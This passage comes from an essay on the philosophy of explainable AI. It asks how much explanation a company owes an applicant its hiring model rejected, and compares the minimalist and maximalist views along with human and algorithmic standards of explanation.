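This calculation is correct for the record it uses. If the employee stayed 21 months but a clerk typed 12, the chain rule still gives −8, and training still moves w towards the wrong answer. Kasirzadeh (2021) says that proofs show both that the equations are true and that they let the algorithm learn with high accuracy, but only the first follows from the proofs. Accuracy also depends on the records, on whether training reaches a good low point, and on whether new applicants resemble past employees.

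The chain rule also held when the network scored Aron. It had to hold in both cases, so it cannot explain why his result differed from hers.

The central limit theorem has the same limitation. It states, roughly, that the sum of many independent random quantities with the same distribution follows a bell curve, whatever the shape of that distribution. Kasirzadeh uses it, together with the law of large numbers, to explain why insurance works. Suppose each customer independently has a 1% chance of losing £10,000, so the expected claim is £100. The average claim typically differs from £100 by about £100 with 100 customers, but by only about £10 with 10,000. This explains why a large insurer is safer than a small one, but not why a particular customer suffered a loss. Kasirzadeh concedes that statistical laws concern groups and that it is hard to say how they justify a decision about one person.

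Räz distinguishes theoretical explanations, which concern whole classes of models, from explanations of single outputs. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that certain kinds of network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. This helps explain how a network could capture the pattern in company X's records, although it doesn't show that training will find that pattern. An engineer who wonders why neural networks work at all may find such results illuminating, but Nora probably won't unless she has the same question.

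Kasirzadeh also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. They show that no learning algorithm beats all others when we average over every possible problem. For example, if Company X has two new applicants, each of whom will either stay 24 months or leave earlier, there are four possible outcomes. A model that predicts both will stay gets two predictions right in one outcome, one right in two outcomes, and none right in the last. If all four outcomes count equally, it averages one right out of two, and so does every other pair of predictions.

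But that condition rarely holds in practice. If people who have stayed in past jobs tend to stay in new ones, the outcomes are not equally likely, and an algorithm that picks up this tendency will do better than one that ignores it. So the theorems show that company X cannot defend its algorithm by calling it the best in general, and must give reasons to think it suits this problem. They do not show that all algorithms are equally good at hiring, or that the choice between them is arbitrary. They bear on whether the company can justify its method, but do not explain what produced Nora's score.

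### Is the objective just another cause?

Kasirzadeh places the chain rule and the loss function under the same heading, although company X could have chosen a different loss function but not a different chain rule. This difference matters on James Woodward's account of causation, in which something is a cause of an outcome if an intervention on it would alter the outcome. An intervention is a change that affects the outcome only through the thing changed. An explanation then needs a generalisation that gives the right result for the actual case and at least one altered case. The objective passes this test, since Nora would get the job if company X predicted performance instead of length of stay and changed nothing else.

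An objective can help explain why the company preferred Aron to Nora, although it applied to both of them. Suppose Aron has five years of experience, a longest job of four years and a one-year gap. If the company predicts length of stay, he scores 3.1 and Nora scores 2.4. If it predicts performance, he scores 3.3 and she scores 3.7, so she gets the only vacancy. A fact that two applicants share can therefore explain the difference between them if changing it would reverse their order. If a rival would beat Nora under both objectives, the objective would not explain why the company preferred that rival.

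Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, agrees that outputs depend on such choices but denies that the dependence is causal. In 2022, Buijsman applied Woodward's account to explainable AI as an account of causes, but now regards a trained model, like other software, as an abstract mathematical object. The same model can run on many computers, and a fault in one of them is not a fault in the model. On this view, nothing inside the model strictly causes anything, but its output would differ if the input did, and the function it computes would differ if the training data or the optimisation procedure did.

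Buijsman gives the example of some facial recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Engineers traced this to training data that consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, and the gap shrank considerably when they made the data more representative. They found the explanation by changing the data and observing the result, as they would with a cause. Buijsman says we can learn about the abstract model from such experiments on a particular computer, as long as there are no bugs or malfunctions.

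That exception is a reason to keep talking about causes in Nora's case. She asked why a company rejected her on a particular day, and that rejection is an event, not an abstract object. If a faulty disk had corrupted her record, the disk would belong in the explanation even though the abstract model contained no error. The company's choice of target was also an event. It may have happened at a meeting where somebody could have argued for a different target.

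Maximalism therefore doesn't need non-causal explanation. The training data, the representation of the person and the objective all belong in the account because changing them can change the result, whether we call that dependence causal, as Woodward does, or mathematical, as Buijsman now does. Kasirzadeh's 2019 paper classes representation as a non-causal element, but changing it can also change the result, since Nora would get the job if company X counted her year of care as experience. A maximalist who gave up non-causal explanation would lose the general theorems, which helped Nora little. A more serious loss would be the explanation for the applicant with three years of experience, who would have failed however she had rearranged her career.

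### The class graded on a curve

Some of what affects a decision lies outside both the model and the company. Smart and Kasirzadeh call an explanation socio-structural if it shows how institutions, norms and inequalities contribute to a model's outputs. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher announces that a class of 50 will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam doesn't fully explain her grade, because several students might have written original and thoughtful exams. Mary got the A because hers was the best exam in a class where the teacher allowed only one.

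The grading curve explains why a second excellent exam would have earned a B. It doesn't explain why Mary got the A rather than her neighbour, since the curve applied equally to both. Similarly, if Aron and Nora had both passed the threshold, Company X's single vacancy would explain why it still had to reject one of them.

Smart and Kasirzadeh also draw on the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who compares explanations of why women remain economically worse off than men. An individualistic explanation is that more women than men choose to put raising children ahead of a well-paid career. A structural explanation describes the arrangements that make women likely to choose this, such as who is expected to look after children and how employers treat people who do. Women do make these choices, but the structural explanation accounts for the pattern among them.

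Their invented hiring model shows what this adds to an explanation by design. The model recommends men over women for senior jobs at a technology company. SHAP attributes the preference for one man to his ten years of leadership, which add 0.4 to his score, while a woman's seven years add only 0.2 to hers. Auditors then find that the company trained the model on its hiring from 2000 to 2020, when 85% of its executives were men. The model also deducts 0.1 points per year for career gaps longer than six months. Gaps average 2.5 years among the 40% of women who have them, and one year among the 10% of men who do. Averaged over all candidates of each sex, the deduction is about 0.1 points for women and 0.01 for men.

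A design explanation can cover the deduction and the training data, but a socio-structural explanation is needed to show why the deduction falls ten times as heavily on women. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute this disparity to the expectation that women will do most of the caring for children and relatives. Both kinds of explanation also apply to the hospital case, where the choice of target explains why lower costs led to lower scores, and unequal access to care helps explain why the costs were lower.

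They suggest remedies including a cap on the points for continuous experience, a new feature that rewards varied careers, and 500 added profiles of successful executives who took time out, at least half of them women. They also propose that a person review any candidate whom the model ranks lower mainly because of a gap. The company could make all of these changes itself, and none of them alters who looks after children. So the socio-structural explanation adds to the design explanation here rather than replacing it. It helps the company see which design features to change and why another model trained on similar careers may well have the same problem.

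A social-structural explanation is also harder to establish. Company X can test its deduction for career gaps by running the model again, but it can't run a similar test of how a different division of childcare would change the outcome. Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations require sociological expertise and are not always useful. These explanations are also better at explaining group patterns than single cases. Nora took her year out to care for a relative, but a man who took a year out to travel would lose the same 0.4 points under company X's formula, and expectations about women would not explain his loss.

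### Where should an explanation stop?

If everything that contributed to a decision helps explain it, the explanation of Nora's rejection has no end. The power station that supplied the company's computers contributed to it, as did the teacher who taught the company's engineer calculus and the bankruptcy that cut short Nora's longest job. Kasirzadeh's six kinds of explanation leave out the power station, but she gives no rule for limiting the list to those six. In 2024, she and Smart added social structure to the things that can explain an output.

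Räz thinks that the complete history of a model, with its training data and every step of its training, is too large to explain anything, because people must be able to grasp an explanation, at least with training or guidance. This is awkward for maximalists who want the whole history in one explanation, but less so for those who want the company to keep the history on file so that different people can draw different explanations from it.

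The most natural way to limit which facts can explain a decision is to use the contrast in the question. If Nora asks why the company chose Aron and not her, the power station isn't part of the answer, because it powered the computer that scored them both, and no change to it would have put her ahead. But a contrast can leave out too much. Räz points out that people usually compare different inputs to the same model, but they could also ask why the company used this model or dataset and not another. Nora cannot ask about an alternative she has never heard of. An open question such as "Why did I get this result?" is vaguer, but it doesn't exclude the answer she most needs.

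An explanation can also be true yet leave out a cause that would have produced the same result by itself. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, describes a bank's system that rejects a loan applicant because his employment contract is too short, but would have rejected him anyway because of his ethnicity. The bank can truthfully cite the contract, but a longer one would not get him accepted. McDonnell recommends asking why the system rejected him rather than accepted him, which the contract alone can't answer. Asking this reveals the omission only if someone checks whether changing the cited cause would change the outcome.

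The audience's purpose can also limit which facts an explanation includes. Páez proposes judging understanding by what people can do with it, such as predicting the effect of a change, repairing the system or getting a better result from it. By this standard, the explanation Nora receives should leave out anything that doesn't help her contest the decision or prepare her next application. This is sensible advice about what to tell her, but she may not know what would help, and the company has its own reasons for deciding that for her.

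Räz also separates what people want explained from what explains it. Nora may not care how the network works and still need a fact about its training to understand her score. Minimalists would confuse the two if they argued that applicants don't need to hear about training because they don't ask about it. An audience's purpose also can't turn an irrelevant fact into an explanation, even if the audience is satisfied with it.

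Woodward's account suggests keeping only what somebody could change. That excludes the chain rule at once. It matters a great deal, though, who the somebody is:

| Fact | Would changing it alter Nora's result? | Who could change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her longest job lasted 2 years | Yes, 3.2 years would be enough | Nora, in future jobs |
| The form counts care as a gap | Yes, she would score 3.1 | Company X |
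| The target is length of stay | Yes, she would score 3.7 with performance as the target | Company X |
| Women do most family care | Possibly, but nobody can test it on her case | Governments, employers and families, over years |
| The chain rule holds | It could not be otherwise | Nobody |

An explanation limited to what Nora could change would contain only the first row, and she would think her career was the whole problem. In McDonnell's case the same limit would hide the discrimination, because the applicant can't change his ethnicity. Extending the limit to what anyone could change would include the company's choices, but it would also again include the power station, which somebody could have switched off.

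Kasirzadeh limits an explanation by the stakes of the decision, which are high in hiring and low in sorting pictures of dogs. The stakes are a good guide to how much effort to put into an explanation, since it costs money to retrain a model with another target or to study who takes career breaks. But they do not distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and the power station is as irrelevant to hiring as it is to sorting pictures of dogs.

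Only a contrast (why this outcome rather than another), together with a check on what would change the outcome, can distinguish the facts that explain a decision from those that were merely present. The maximalist can accept this and still ask for much more than a minimalist does. When a job is at stake, the maximalist can insist that the company be ready to answer several such questions: why Nora rather than Aron, why this target rather than another, and why these records rather than a fairer set. For a picture of a poodle, answering "why not a sheep?" is probably enough.

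## Do algorithms owe more explanation than human decision-makers?

Few employers could answer such questions about a human recruiter. If a manager at company X had rejected Nora's application, they might have said, "You've moved around a lot, and we need someone who'll stay." Nobody would have asked for a history of the experiences that shaped the manager's judgement, or for a scan of the manager's brain. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that algorithms should not have to meet a higher standard than this.

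### The case for an equal standard

Zerilli and colleagues think people should have a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to the kind of explanation that some regulators want. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said that full technical transparency was imperative in areas such as law, medicine and finance, even if it made systems somewhat less accurate. Judges, doctors and loan officers cannot provide comparable transparency about their own decision-making.

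Evidence from law and psychology suggests that human decisions can also be hard to explain and review. One review found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, although most of them try hard to be impartial. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, so that part of the judge's reasoning mostly escapes review. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence but can't observe how their brain weighed them. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant within seconds and sincerely give another reason afterwards.

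The argument rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three "stances", or ways of explaining and predicting behaviour. The physical stance relies on physics and chemistry. The design stance relies on how a thing's parts are meant to work together, as when a child knows what the buttons on a video recorder are for. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a home, those reasons explain her evening very well, and listing her brain states would only obscure them.

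People justify their decisions from the intentional stance, so Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithmic decisions should be justified in a similar way. They would accept either a list of how strongly each factor counted or a statement of what would have changed the result. In one of their examples, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

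This supports the minimalist conception, at least as a view of what to tell Nora. But "design" means different things in the two debates. Dennett's design stance concerns how a system's parts work, while Kasirzadeh's design explanations concern the choices people made in building it. Company X can describe its choice of target in terms of beliefs and desires. It wanted staff who would stay, and it believed that people's earlier jobs would show who would. A human manager would say much the same. Holding algorithms and humans to the same standard therefore gives Nora one of the most useful facts on the maximalist's list, though it leaves out the mathematics.

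Zerilli and colleagues answer several arguments for requiring more explanation from algorithms than from people. One is that a single algorithm can judge millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, so they think the standard should depend on the stakes and not on who decides. Another is that committee members have to justify themselves to each other, but those justifications may be poor. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies", even though this gave no real reason.

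Another argument for requiring more explanation of algorithms is that nobody can punish an algorithm for its mistakes. One reply is that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them astray, and machines have no such motives. This reply is weaker, because the company using the algorithm does have motives. It may save money by using a carelessly built model, and it will have less reason to improve the model if nobody can find out how the model works.

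They concede that a higher standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators could then reasonably try to get the best out of it.

### A plane crash and an unreadable feature

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) give two arguments for a double standard. The first, their "argument from determination", builds on Kasirzadeh's premise that design determines outputs. An explanation that leaves out the design may therefore be inadequate.

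Their example, which Kasirzadeh also cites, is the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board. A sensor on the Boeing 737 Max sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle, and the stability software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That description is accurate, but it omits the software's reliance on a single sensor, which engineers most needed to know about.

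This may not carry over to hiring. Everyone could see that the crash was a failure, whereas company X's model may have rejected Nora exactly as the company intended. Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest only that their example extends to other artefacts that malfunction because of a technical detail.

However, the two cases are more alike than they seem. The sensor malfunctioned, but the software responded to the false reading as its design allowed. The hospital algorithm is even more like the hiring case. It did not malfunction, but because it was designed to predict costs, many of the sickest patients did not get help. So the argument from determination also applies to systems that work as designed.

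Hiring has no event like a crash that prompts people to investigate. Rejection letters look alike, so no one suspects a problem until someone examines the design. The argument therefore strongly supports a maximalist conception of what auditors should be able to find out, but gives less support to telling every applicant about every design choice.

The second argument concerns what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures and has 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of one pixel. One of its hidden nodes might calculate:

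x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Whether a network labels a picture "dog" could depend on a quantity that people have no word for, in which case they cannot say what the network "believes" about the picture. Even if it is true that the network would have chosen "dog" had the second pixel been blue, this might not help anyone predict how it will label the next picture. Dennett allows talk of a system's beliefs only where such talk reliably predicts its behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that in a case like this, only design explanations are available, not explanations by reasons.

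Company X's model is easier to describe, because its inputs are things like age and education instead of pixels. The company can test whether the model is a proper black box. Suppose it passes half of 1,000 applicants, and an analyst tries to predict its decisions using only the statement "it favours people who stayed long in earlier jobs". If the analyst gets 950 right, the statement seems to meet Dennett's condition. If the analyst gets 550 right, which is little better than tossing a coin, the company shouldn't present the statement as the model's reason.

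Even then, a fact about the system's design would not explain the result just because an explanation by reasons was missing. Nora would learn nothing about her 19 months from the number of layers in the network. Knowing the target or the training data might help her, but only if a different target or different data would have changed her result.

### Access, control and responsibility

Günther and Kasirzadeh also give a more general reason for requiring more transparency from algorithms. They and their opponents agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, and algorithms can be made more transparent than people. Design explanations sometimes matter for people too. When a neurological disorder makes someone involuntarily swear at strangers, the explanation is the disorder rather than a desire to insult them. But scientists rarely know enough about the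 brain to explain a decision this way, while engineers can inspect an algorithm and change it.

The ability to experiment on an algorithm is a much better argument for expecting more explanation from it than the ability to inspect it, since nobody can read a reason off a million weights. Company X can resubmit Nora's application with only her gender changed, or retrain the model on performance ratings and score her again. It cannot make a manager forget Nora and read the same application as if a man had sent it. Researchers can send managers matched applications from invented men and women, but this shows a pattern across managers, not what decided Nora's case.

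The strongest support for the maximalist conception in this debate is that developers can find out whether a design choice made a difference by retraining the model without it. This takes few resources for a small hiring model, but the argument weakens as retraining requires more.

Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people are more responsible for the algorithms they design than for other people, whom they do not design. This is true, but Company X also chooses and trains its managers, and it might give them a scoring sheet that deducts points for career gaps. It would be just as responsible for that sheet as for a weight of −0.4 in a formula. Responsibility is therefore a reason to ask about any rule the company has chosen, whether a person or a computer applies it.

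In a footnote, they add that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. They don't develop this reason, but it deserves more attention. A manager, for example, could reasonably refuse to discuss the childhood experiences behind a hunch. A model's owner may still have trade secrets to protect.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that AI systems are opaque in a more dangerous way than people are. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may find new ways to discriminate. Some of Hill's examples concern AI that threatens humanity's survival, but the point also applies to hiring. Lawyers know the usual forms of prejudice against women, but they might never think to check whether a hiring system penalises some combination of postcode,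 hobby and graduation year.

A familiar prejudice that most managers share can still shut the same people out everywhere. Hill's argument is also a better reason to test models than to give Nora a longer explanation, because she could not detect a new form of discrimination from her own case.

### Does a model have reasons?

Algorithms and humans can be held to an equal standard of explanation only if someone can give reasons for an algorithm's output. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that this is possible. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that really count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acted on. A person may eat spinach believing it to be a good source of iron, and this is their motivating reason even though spinach is not a good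 source of iron. They hold that a piece of information can be a system's motivating reason if it plays the right role in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. They consider LIME a good starting point for finding such reasons.

Baum and colleagues imagine a human resources manager, Herbert, who places an applicant called April in his top three. She has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The company's system leaves her out of its top three. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell whether the system is biased against Black women or has detected a pattern he missed, such as a tendency for applicants with April's combination of qualifications to leave quickly for better jobs. Whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that he is then not directly responsible for any wrong he does her, because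 people are morally responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects calling the outputs of explainable AI methods "reasons" under either of the main philosophical views of reason explanation. On one view, reasons are causal or dispositional states, and Graff finds it unclear how such states in a black-box model could amount to regarding something as a point in favour. On the other, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff prefers to call the outputs causal explanations, and warns that users who take them for reasons may rely on them too much.

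Graff seems right about a formula like company X's, which subtracts 0.4 points for each year of career gap but does not regard gaps as bad. There is also a practical difference, because a LIME explanation does not commit the model to anything. By contrast, if a manager tells Nora that short jobs count against her and then hires someone with shorter ones, she can accuse the manager of inconsistency.

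But Herbert needs only facts that he can treat as reasons, and a causal explanation can supply these even if the model has no reasons of its own. In April's case, the explanation would have to include more than LIME provides. LIME might show that her degree lowered her score, but not that people with her qualifications leave early. To learn that, Herbert would need to know that the system predicts length of stay, and what happened to similar employees in the past. So although Baum and colleagues, like minimalists, want short explanations fitted to the audience, the explanation in their own example would have to include facts about what the system predicts and the data it was trained on.

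### Explaining a rejection and justifying it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use the same distinction between kinds of reasons to argue that explanation matters less than people think. An explanation must give motivating reasons, which they say post-hoc methods cannot do, whereas a justification needs only normative reasons. Doctors recommend paracetamol because it has a long record of working, even though they don't fully understand how it relieves pain. An American appeals court checks for errors and asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the judge's true motives.

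They also describe an algorithm that allocates donated organs by sensible, public criteria, but also lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. Although everyone could understand this algorithm, nobody should trust it. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model can be trusted even if nobody can explain it.

The sports car example shows that an explanation may fail to justify a decision, but also that explanations are useful, because someone had to find the rule before anyone could object to it. Some decisions are also wrong because of their motivating reason. Suppose company X rejected Nora because she is a woman, and noticed afterwards that her short stays in earlier jobs would have been enough to reject her. The company now has a respectable normative reason, but it has still wronged her. The comparison with paracetamol doesn't cover such cases, since a drug can't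 relieve pain for a discriminatory reason.

Their argument therefore does not excuse company X from finding out what produced its decisions. It counts against a minimalist view that requires the company only to help Nora understand which features mattered, because the company would still have to defend using those features. A maximalist explanation doesn't provide that defence either, but it identifies the choices that need defending.

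### What Nora needs in order to act

The answer is clearer if we ask what explanations are for. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues for a moral right based on "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to represent her interests to those who make the rules, follow the rules, and challenge mistakes or unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these because he never learns what he is accused of. Vredenburgh's argument applies to opaque bureaucracies like this one as much as to algorithms. She still thinks algorithms should face requirements at least as strict as those for people, partly because computer scientists have made explanations of algorithms easy to produce.

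Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have known how to act on a "red" score.

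She makes a similar point about employers who reject people because of their credit scores. An applicant who learns that this was the reason is unlikely to know that the employer is using the score to measure trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful measure of it. To contest the decision, the applicant needs to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant, which a list of influential features would not include.

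Vredenburgh wants people to know the rules in outline, the main reasons for them, and what generally causes the outcomes they reward, but not every technical detail. She describes an Australian government system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. If someone earned $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, the system would assign her $500 for every fortnight, so she would appear to have claimed benefits while earning. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notices.

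Like maximalists, she would include the rule and the reasons for choosing it, but she would leave out what people can't use, as minimalists do. Where even the outline is hard to follow, she would provide free expert help, much as welfare offices once provided caseworkers. An expert who saw many applicants like Behm could also notice that several employers were rejecting the same people.

Vredenburgh's argument supports Nora's claim less than one might expect. The right covers institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, and she leaves open how many hiring decisions it covers. Being rejected by a single employer usually matters less than being refused credit. Nora's claim would be stronger if many employers used the same model, or if there were signs that the model treated women unfairly.

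Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide explanations that satisfy the moral motives for a right to explanation. She recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes. This would help a regulator find out whether company X hires fairly overall, but it would not correct Nora's record if someone had typed her 3.2 years in one job as 2.

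### Can a statistic about a group justify a decision about one person?

Zerilli and colleagues list one kind of explanation in which a driver learns that 31% of people in her age group qualified for the cheapest insurance. She might object that this is a fact about other people. April could make the same objection if the system marked her down because people with similar qualifications had left early.

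The objection does not in itself support a double standard, because people rely on group statistics too, and if this is unfair to Nora, it is unfair whether a person or an algorithm does it. A manager who says that applicants who move around a lot won't stay is also generalising, probably from fewer cases.

A statistic can help to justify a policy. If earlier jobs predict length of stay, and company X can't learn much more about applicants at a reasonable cost, it has some reason to use job history. But this does not entitle the company to tell Nora that she would have left. In the earlier example, the average stay of past employees with histories like hers fell below the threshold only because some of them had temporary contracts.

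If Nora applied for a permanent job, she should be compared with the others, and the average no longer justifies rejecting her. The company would have to check its training data to find this out, and a manager who rejected her because of the same average would owe her the same check.

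## What does each conception ask of the people involved?

Nora couldn't check the training data for temporary contracts herself, because she has no access to it. Even inside company X, the engineer who can read the data may not know that such contracts matter, and the manager who knows this may never have seen the data. What people must do to use an explanation therefore depends on their role.

### Six roles and their critics

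*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system. Creators build or own it. Operators enter the inputs and receive the outputs, and executors use those outputs to make decisions. Decision subjects are the people the decisions affect, and data subjects are the people whose personal data trained the model. Examiners audit or investigate the system.

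Company X and its engineers are creators, the assistant who uploads applications is an operator, and the hiring manager is the executor. Nora is the decision subject, and the former employees are data subjects. Roles can change. In an appeal against a bail decision, for example, the defendant's lawyers become examiners, and Nora's lawyer would become one if she sued.

Tomsett and colleagues separate explanations of outputs from transparency, which they define as information about a system's workings and training data. They say creators and examiners need both. Former employees see no outputs, so only transparency can help them. Tomsett and colleagues think an executor who doesn't also operate the system probably has little use for transparency. April's case suggests otherwise, since Herbert needed facts about the target and the training data.

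Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches the six roles to four questions adapted from David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science. Operators ask what the system does. A bank teller, for instance, needs to know that dates of birth must be entered as YYYYMMDD. Most of the others ask why the system does what it does, and the answer has to connect the numbers to things outside the computer. A bank manager needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk, and an examiner needs to know whether the system links a foreign birthplace to risk. Creators ask how the system gets from input to output, and sometimes where in the hardware it does so.

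A heatmap, or saliency map, shows which parts of an input a system responds to. It can also show why, if people recognise what it highlights. Zednik retells a probably untrue story about a network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy tanks but had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. A heatmap would have highlighted the clouds, so people could have seen that the network was relying on the weather.

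To find out how a network works, researchers have to look inside it. Hupkes and colleagues did this with networks that solve sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). After reading the 3, a network that works out the inner bracket first should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. They used a second network to read the first one's internal state, and the readings fitted the running total better. An engineer could use a finding like this, but few decision subjects would ask for it.

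This matching suits a minimalist because each audience gets an answer to its own question. But even answering Nora's "why" may involve the training data, since the answer could be that former employees whose earlier jobs were short left sooner. And none of the four questions is about why company X wanted to predict length of stay.

Kasirzadeh objects that Zednik's scheme covers what people need to know but not the values by which they judge a system. She also adds ethicists, philosophers, social scientists and other critics, whom the six roles omit. These critics differ from auditors, although one could count both as examiners, as *Beyond Technocratic XAI* does when it groups advocacy organisations with auditors. An auditor usually has access to the system and a standard to apply, such as a discrimination law. A sociologist who asks why the company counts care as a career gap is questioning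 the standard, and can do so only if the company has made public what its form counts.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* also rates how much each group knows. Developers rate high on technical knowledge and low on domain knowledge, operators such as doctors are the reverse, and auditors are in between. Decision subjects rate low on both. The low rating for domain knowledge seems wrong for hiring, because Nora may know more about her line of work than the engineer, and she certainly knows more about her own career.

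Neither conception comes with a list of duties. Applied to company X, they would ask roughly the following:

| Role | Minimalist conception | Maximalist conception |
|---|---|---|
| Creators: engineers and owners | Supply short, faithful reasons; know what each audience can grasp; test the explanations on applicants | Supply a record of the data, features, target and loss function; know why they chose each; defend the choices |
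| Operators: staff who upload applications | Supply correct entries; know what each field means; fix typing errors | Also supply facts that the form has no field for; know what the form leaves out; report it |
| Executors: the hiring manager | Supply the main reason for the decision; know what a score of 19 months means; check the reason against the CV | Also supply the reason for the threshold; know the target and its weaknesses; overrule the model where they matter |
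| Decision subjects: Nora | Supply an accurate CV; know which features counted; contest the result or reapply | Also supply context; know the main design choices, or find someone who does; give time to the record |
| Data subjects: former employees | Supply their records; know little about the model; correct errors | Also supply context, such as why they left; know how the company uses their records; object if they disagree |
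| Examiners: auditors, regulators, lawyers | Supply a verdict on whether explanations match the model; know how the methods work; query the model | Also supply a verdict on the design; know statistics and hiring; retrain the model with other targets |
| Critics: ethicists, social scientists | Supply comment on the explanations that applicants receive; know what these omit; ask for more | Supply arguments about the company's aims; know the social background; challenge the target and the form |

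The maximalist conception means more work for everyone, most of it for creators and examiners. Nora's share depends on how much of the record she is expected to read.

### Keeping the record and checking it

Engineers already have forms for recording their choices. Datasheets describe a dataset, and model cards describe a trained model. In 2021, Anik and Bunt studied data-centric explanations, which present similar information to users. According to *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), these explanations cover the dataset's size and source, who collected it and how they labelled it. They also cover the gender, race, age and country of the people in it, its recommended uses and its potential problems. The 2023 paper proposes extending this to the whole development process, which would require engineers to examine assumptions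 they normally take for granted.

Such a form could still miss the temporary contracts at company X. Contract type is not a demographic fact, so it would appear on the form only if somebody thought to list it as a potential problem. A human resources officer is more likely than an engineer to think of it, so the company would need to involve both.

It is easiest to record a choice when making it. An engineer can write "we chose length of stay because replacing staff is expensive" in a minute, but someone who looks for the reason three years later may find only the code. Defending the choice takes longer. The company would have to show that length of stay is a reasonable measure of a good employee, and it might find that it isn't.

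Not everyone should see the whole record. If company X compares Nora with Aron, she learns something about Aron's career. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving people different access according to their role, partly to protect personal data and intellectual property. They add that a lender may worry that applicants will learn enough to game the system. These are fair reasons for some limits, but Tomsett and colleagues expect a system's owners, who may have something to hide, to decide how much each role sees.

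Former employees have a particular interest in the record. If one of them asks company X to delete their data, the model may not change, because a neural network's weights stay the same until someone retrains it. A model that compares each applicant directly with stored cases would change as soon as the data was deleted. Tomsett and colleagues think people may want to know this before they ask.

Examiners need access to the system and relevant expertise as well as paperwork. To investigate a past decision, they need the system to respond as it did at the time, so company X would have to keep every version of the model it had used. To test the target, they would also need the training data and the skill to retrain the model. The researchers who studied the hospital algorithm needed statistics to compare targets and medical knowledge to measure how sick the patients were. An auditor of company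 X would similarly need to know something about staff turnover.

Some businesses already have people who do part of this work. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) identifies three roles in industry: model builders, model consumers, and "breakers", whose job resembles an examiner's.

Sheh and Monteath say that researchers have largely forgotten explanations of how training produced a model. They imagine a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A saliency map would show which part of the image led to the error, but the training data might show where else the robot will make the same mistake. They also suggest that investigators, who demand the most information, may be the easiest audience to write for, because they have a strong reason to work through it. This supports giving examiners a full record, but not necessarily giving one to Nora, who also has other jobs to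 apply for.

### Trusting what a short explanation leaves out

If company X gives Nora only a short explanation, she has to trust the company's choice of what to leave out. She may not notice that anything is missing.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people recognise such gaps. The study recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease: a ranking of features by importance, a chart of how the prediction changes with two features, a counterfactual, and the complete model, which was either an equation or a decision tree. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

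When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of participants judged it correctly with the chart, 68% with the ranking, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the complete model. They did much worse on statements that the explanation left open. Even with the counterfactual, which had the best result, only 39% realised that they could not infer the answer.

One of the open statements was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. A ranking can't show whether this is true, because it shows how much a feature matters but not in which direction. Nora would wrongly infer a direction if she heard that experience was an important feature and concluded that more experience must help. With both the ranking and the complete model, participants who misjudged the open statement were more confident than those who saw that they could not judge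 it.

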